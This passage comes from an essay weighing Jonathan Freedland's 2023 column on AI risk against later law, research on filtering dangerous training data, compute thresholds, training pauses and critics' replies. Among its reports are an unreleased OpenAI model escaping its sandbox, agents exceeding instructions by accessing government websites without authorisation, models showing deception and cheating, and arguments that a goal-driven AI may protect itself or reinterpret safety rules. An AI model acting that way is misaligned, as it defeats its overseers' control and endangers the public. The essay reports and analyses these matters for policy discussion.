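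He also objects that AI companies "suck up the entire internet" without regard for the people who own its contents. The Guardian Weekly version omits the complaint about ownership, the data issue on which the law has moved furthest. The AI Act requires companies to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of what they trained on, and the Commission can now enforce both duties. But EU copyright law generally lets companies mine work unless its owners object, so a company can comply and still use much material whose owners never agreed.

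American law on the question comes mostly from the courts. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use and so needed no permission. He did not apply this to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling discourages piracy but gives authors no general right to refuse the use of their books for training.

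Personal details already had some legal protection in Europe when Freedland wrote. Italy's privacy regulator had forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks that spring. OpenAI brought it back after giving people more information and a way to object to the use of their data. Freedland's proposal seems to require retraining the models without real people's personal details, which OpenAI did not have to do.

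### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Freedland's most interesting technical idea is to keep "biotech or nuclear knowhow" out of AI models. Developers have mostly let models learn from nearly everything, then trained them to refuse dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get a model to answer anyway, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train the refusals away. Freedland's approach would remove the material before training, using a separate program to scan the documents and discard those on subjects such as making a virus more dangerous.

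Researchers have since found that this can work. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues used filtered text to train models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that encode what a model has learned. The models stayed poor at questions relevant to biological weapons even after the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine might be much less safe.

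In experiments published in January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest filtered models performed about as well as ordinary models trained with 7,000 times less compute. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging because these models were small by commercial standards.

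Filtering can't remove everything a very capable model could work out from ordinary science. Much of the same biology is needed for medicine, including the search for antibiotics that Freedland praises. Some companies have adopted the method anyway. OpenAI said it had filtered material about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers for the open-weight models it released in August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced models lists data filtering as one possible safeguard, but neither the EU nor the United States requires it.

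### Limits on training compute

Freedland wants governments to restrict the total computation used to train an AI model. They could set a ceiling and enforce it by tracking chips and inspecting data centres. A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is to multiply the model's parameters by its training tokens, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations.

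Existing laws use compute to pick out models for extra scrutiny, but a company that exceeds the threshold can carry on training. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as Biden's order did. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but its aim was to hold back a rival, and American companies remained free to buy as many as they could.

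On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, so a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI systems that do research on algorithms could speed up this progress further, without much growth in the size of training runs.

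If so, a fixed ceiling gets weaker every year, because the same compute produces a more capable model. It also gets harder to enforce as smaller data centres become able to produce dangerous models. On the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models could have used more than 10^26.

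That reply weakens the case for compute limits but does not defeat it. McCandlish still regards computing power as an essential foundation of AI research. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10^25, even though it expects the change to bring more of its own models under regulation. But the EU already uses that figure, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon cross it and that experts wanted it updated. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve, but had not done so by late July. A government that adopted Freedland's cap would have to keep revising it and would also need tests of what models can do.

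### A pause on development

Freedland endorses a pause but jokes that it could take six months "just to organise a meeting". The first international summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023, more than seven months after the pause letter. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks, but none agreed to a pause. The New Statesman had argued in August that commercial competition and geopolitical rivalry left "no chance of any pause".

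Three years later, in August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

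OpenAI paused again on 20 September. Its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and some had accessed government websites without authorisation, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company resumed on 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the new precautions, which include a ban on live internet access during frontier training.

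This was the closest thing so far to the pause Freedland wanted, and OpenAI's reason for it was similar to his. But it lasted 11 days, OpenAI alone decided when to restart, and no law required its competitors to join. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Such a rule could be more useful than a six-month pause, because training would continue only once there was evidence that it was safe.

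OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also suggested that several companies could each promise not to cross a given level of capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, doesn't affect this measure. A company could stay under the limit and still make its model much more capable.

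US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would make some existing AI illegal. Congress has not passed it, and in November Casar said his priority for the next session was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

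## How did readers and critics respond?

Web searches found only two direct replies to Freedland's column, both letters to the Guardian. Roger Haines argued that AI lacks the evolved drives behind human self-interest, so the threat comes from people misusing it. Paul Huxley raised Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A third letter printed with theirs, by Phyl Hyde, answered a different article. No other columnist or blogger seems to have replied to Freedland by name, though the searches could easily have missed social media posts and readers' comments. Many more people criticised the general alarm about AI that spring, and much of what they wrote also applies to his column.

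### Does a machine need evolved drives to do harm?

Haines argues, much as LeCun does, that evolution gave people their drive to look after themselves and that nobody has bred AI that way. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must want to live.

A chess program has no desire to stay switched on, yet it exploits weaknesses in its opponent's position because its programmers built it to choose moves that lead to a win. To pursue a goal, a system needs only a way to choose actions that bring the goal closer, and training can supply that. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio pointed out that most systems trained by reinforcement learning already had goals of this kind. He added that instrumental convergence could lead such a system to protect itself.

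People could also give an AI the missing drive on purpose. Bengio mentioned ChaosGPT, a program that someone had jokingly told to destroy humanity but that was far too weak to try. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he suggested that a few people might deliberately give a powerful AI the goal of preserving itself because they valued intelligence more than humanity. Language models can also pick up human-like behaviour from the text they learn from, which was written by humans, who did evolve. A model that only imitates self-interest could still do damage if it controlled real software.

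Bengio agreed with part of Haines's argument. He was confident that engineers could build a very capable machine that answered questions and had no goals. But someone else could then write a simple program that keeps asking the machine what to do next and carries out the answers, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT in 2023. So AI could be as harmless as Haines thought only if everyone chose to build it that way. By early 2026, some of the most advanced models had shown early signs of deception and cheating, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), even though they had no evolved drives.

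Haines's argument about misuse is stronger. Freedland would have agreed with him, since people are responsible for the harm in two of the column's three dangers. On 9 June, Church Times' *Press* (2023), a review of the week's newspapers, similarly complained that journalists worried about AI out of control when they should fear AI "thoroughly controlled by malevolent actors". But showing that misuse is likely doesn't rule out loss of control.

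### Asimov's laws

Asimov set out his laws in a 1942 short story. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. The last law would give a robot the instinct for self-preservation that Haines thought machines lacked, though it ranks below human safety.

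Asimov built many of his plots on ways the laws could go wrong, and researchers have found similar problems. Bengio pointed out in his FAQ that an AI may understand what people want and still not do it. In his 2024 essay he compared a very capable AI to a team of corporate lawyers. If the AI's main goal is hard to reach without breaking a safety rule, it will look for a reading of the rule that permits what it was going to do anyway. A word like "harm" has many possible readings. Developers also have to train a language model to follow a law and then test whether the training worked, because they can't write the law into the model as ordinary code.

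Still, Asimov was right to rank his laws. Shutdown tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that a clear ranking can prevent confusion in today's models, but a far more capable model might not follow it.

### The harm AI was already doing

The most common criticism that spring was that talk of extinction drew attention away from the damage AI and its owners were already doing. Floreani (2023), a digital rights activist in Melbourne, made this argument in *Yes, you should be worried about AI*, which the Guardian published on 30 May, four days after Freedland's column. Phyl Hyde was answering this article. Floreani does not mention Freedland, though a repost of her article shows his headline and name between two paragraphs, apparently as a link to related reading.

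The other leading critics do not either. Malik (2023), in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, an Observer column of 11 June, was responding to the extinction statement. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan were also responding to it in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day the statement appeared.

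Naughton and Malik had both expressed this view before. In *Misplaced fears of an ‘evil’ ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done*, published in the Observer in March, Naughton called it "daft" to treat chatbots as human and said readers should worry about corporate grabs and environmental damage. Malik had been warning against panic over AI since at least 2018, when the Observer ran one of his columns under a headline about "techno panic".

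Malik's main example in 2023 was Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man. Police stopped him in November 2022 as he drove into Atlanta and arrested him for two thefts in New Orleans, although he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail while his family paid thousands of dollars to lawyers. The police had relied entirely on a mistaken facial recognition match, which they described in the warrants as "a credible source". According to Malik, everyone then known to have been arrested in the United States after a false match was Black.

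Malik blamed the people involved more than the software. Officers accepted the match without checking it, hid where it came from and ignored Reid's protests. Malik called the habit of blaming machines for human decisions "moral outsourcing", a term he borrowed from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury. The case supports his view, because a rule requiring other evidence before an arrest would have protected Reid even if the software were just as inaccurate.

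Floreani listed more harms, including biased decisions about welfare and housing, deepfake pornography, and the use of GPT-4 to automate harassment by debt collectors. She was angry that Hinton had called the concerns of Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, two critics who had worked at Google, less "existential" than his own. She replied that AI already threatened the existence of many people, "just not people they care about". She meant threats to individual lives, whereas Hinton meant the survival of the species. But she had found a real gap in the testimony Freedland relied on, because he presented Hinton as the person to listen to and mentioned no one who had raised other concerns from inside the industry.

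### Who gains from the fear?

Floreani thought predictions of doom worked as marketing and let companies such as OpenAI present themselves as responsible guardians against hypothetical dangers, as long as they kept their money and market power. Lazar and colleagues were sharper, warning against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. Malik asked why technology executives kept building products they considered so dangerous.

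One possible answer to Malik is that an executive who believes rivals will build the technology anyway may prefer to build it first, and can be both frightened and greedy. The charge of marketing also fits Freedland less well than the extinction statement. His main source had just left Google and no longer had a product to promote there. Freedland's proposals weren't obviously good for the big companies either. A limit on training compute would restrict the firms that train the largest models and might help smaller competitors catch up. A limit on data could instead protect companies that had already collected what they wanted.

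Lazar and colleagues had a better argument about timing. They thought a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might eventually do, and much sooner. They argued that the statement's signatories should shut down their data centres if they believed current systems might soon kill everyone. If the signatories thought the danger required a further scientific advance, governments should prioritise harms they could reduce now. Lazar and colleagues also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems. Freedland never asks this, even though he calls AI "yet another challenge to democracy".

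Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed the extinction statement, quoted this argument about urgency with approval. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he also repeated his 2018 view that fear of AI reflected society more than it predicted the future. The two camps therefore overlapped more than some of the arguments between them suggested.

Freedland anticipated some of the criticism. He mentions job losses, student essays, fake images, and companies that take people's work and personal details without asking, and he demands transparency from those companies. But he doesn't mention bias, surveillance, or the concentration of power in a few firms. Floreani objected to how he ranks the dangers, since he treats most present harms as a lead-in to something bigger and writes that with AGI "the dangers become graver, if not existential".

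The critics were less convincing about what AI could do. Floreani wrote that GPT-4 was not intelligent and that AGI was nowhere near. Malik described ChatGPT as very good at "cutting and pasting text". Those judgements have aged badly. They matter to the argument because the case for addressing present harms first is stronger if more powerful systems are a long way off.

Lewis made a different kind of objection in the online magazine Spiked in early June. *The problem with AI apocalypticism* attacked Hinton and Harari, two of Freedland's main sources, and blamed the alarm on an elite that had lost faith in human beings. Lewis thought people would decide how to use the technology and that fear was producing needless laws. This criticism fits Freedland rather badly, since he rejects fatalism and ends by insisting that "we are still in charge of our fate". But Freedland thinks being in charge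 means passing laws, whereas Lewis saw the rush to pass them as a symptom of the fear.

### Can governments deal with both?

Bengio took the charge of distraction seriously, having campaigned on AI ethics for years before he began warning about extinction. In his FAQ, he asked whether people should ignore future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He thought publicity about extinction had done more than any earlier effort to get politicians to regulate AI, and that audits and testing would help with both present and future harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial that had criticised talk of an AI doomsday, likewise argued that concentrating on either kind of risk alone would be a handicap.

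Bengio also answered the argument about timing. He argued that laws and treaties can take years or decades, so a danger ten years away may need attention now. This is persuasive if there is a reasonable chance of AGI within ten years. In 2023 Bengio expected superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, but admitted he might be wrong.

But the remedies overlap less than he implied. Facial recognition software takes far less computing power than a leading chatbot, so a cap on training compute would not have helped Reid. Nor would a rule about arrest warrants address AGI, and officials with limited time sometimes have to choose. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk were on subjects connected with extinction. The British organisers said that existing national and international processes were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

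Elsewhere there was little sign that AI's present harms were being neglected. President Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites California's laws on deepfakes as another example, and concludes that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported. These examples can't show what would have happened without the warnings about extinction, but they do rule out the idea that the warnings displaced every other concern.

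### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on 10,800 members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first and third used only Americans, and the second was split evenly between Americans and Britons.

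The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

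Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. Headlines about catastrophe raised their rating of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the same headlines also slightly raised their estimate of AI's capacity for immediate harm, whereas distraction would have lowered it. The increase was smaller in the third experiment and could have been due to chance.

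In the second experiment, however, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. But only the second experiment included British participants, so the third can't rule out a small effect among people more like Freedland's readers.

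The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But they measured opinions straight after reading, and the critics were at least as worried about how months of such coverage might affect the priorities of politicians and companies. *Worries about AI are usually complements, not substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, welcomed the finding but complained that Hoes had called the extinction risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. The writer thought her hostility made the result more believable, since any bias would have pushed her towards the opposite conclusion.

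Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. These findings are about persuasion, so they don't count against Freedland's reasoning. But he wanted readers to demand action from governments, and the BT redundancies he mentioned in only half a sentence might have persuaded them better.

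### Later Guardian columnists

Other Guardian columnists have since written about AI from different angles. Rafael Behr has written about fears of an AI bubble, in which investors have put more money into the technology than they can earn back. A crash could slow the building of data centres, but it would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Investors lost fortunes on railways and early internet companies, but both still changed how people live.

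Schneier became a Guardian columnist in 2026 and said the paper seemed to have an insatiable appetite for AI commentary. In June, *If an AI chatbot misleads you, who is to blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) discussed companies' responsibility for their chatbots' errors, a subject much closer to Floreani's concerns than to Freedland's.

Emma Brockes came closest to repeating Freedland's experience. In April, Brockes (2026) described in *It's finally happened* how a New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman and OpenAI had frightened her. Until then, she had worried mainly about her income and her children's job prospects, and anything bigger "seemed fanciful". Now she took seriously the possibility that an AI asked to fix the climate might eliminate humanity to do it. She also distrusted Altman, which added a fear of corporate power that Freedland had left out.

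Brockes, like Freedland, quoted a chatbot. When she asked ChatGPT whether she would end up in a permanent underclass, it gave her a mild, consoling answer about how people's lives are more fluid than that. It sounded harmless, unlike the menacing Bing chatbot that had alarmed Freedland, and this worried Brockes because it made it hard for her to imagine what governments, armies or criminals might do with the same technology.
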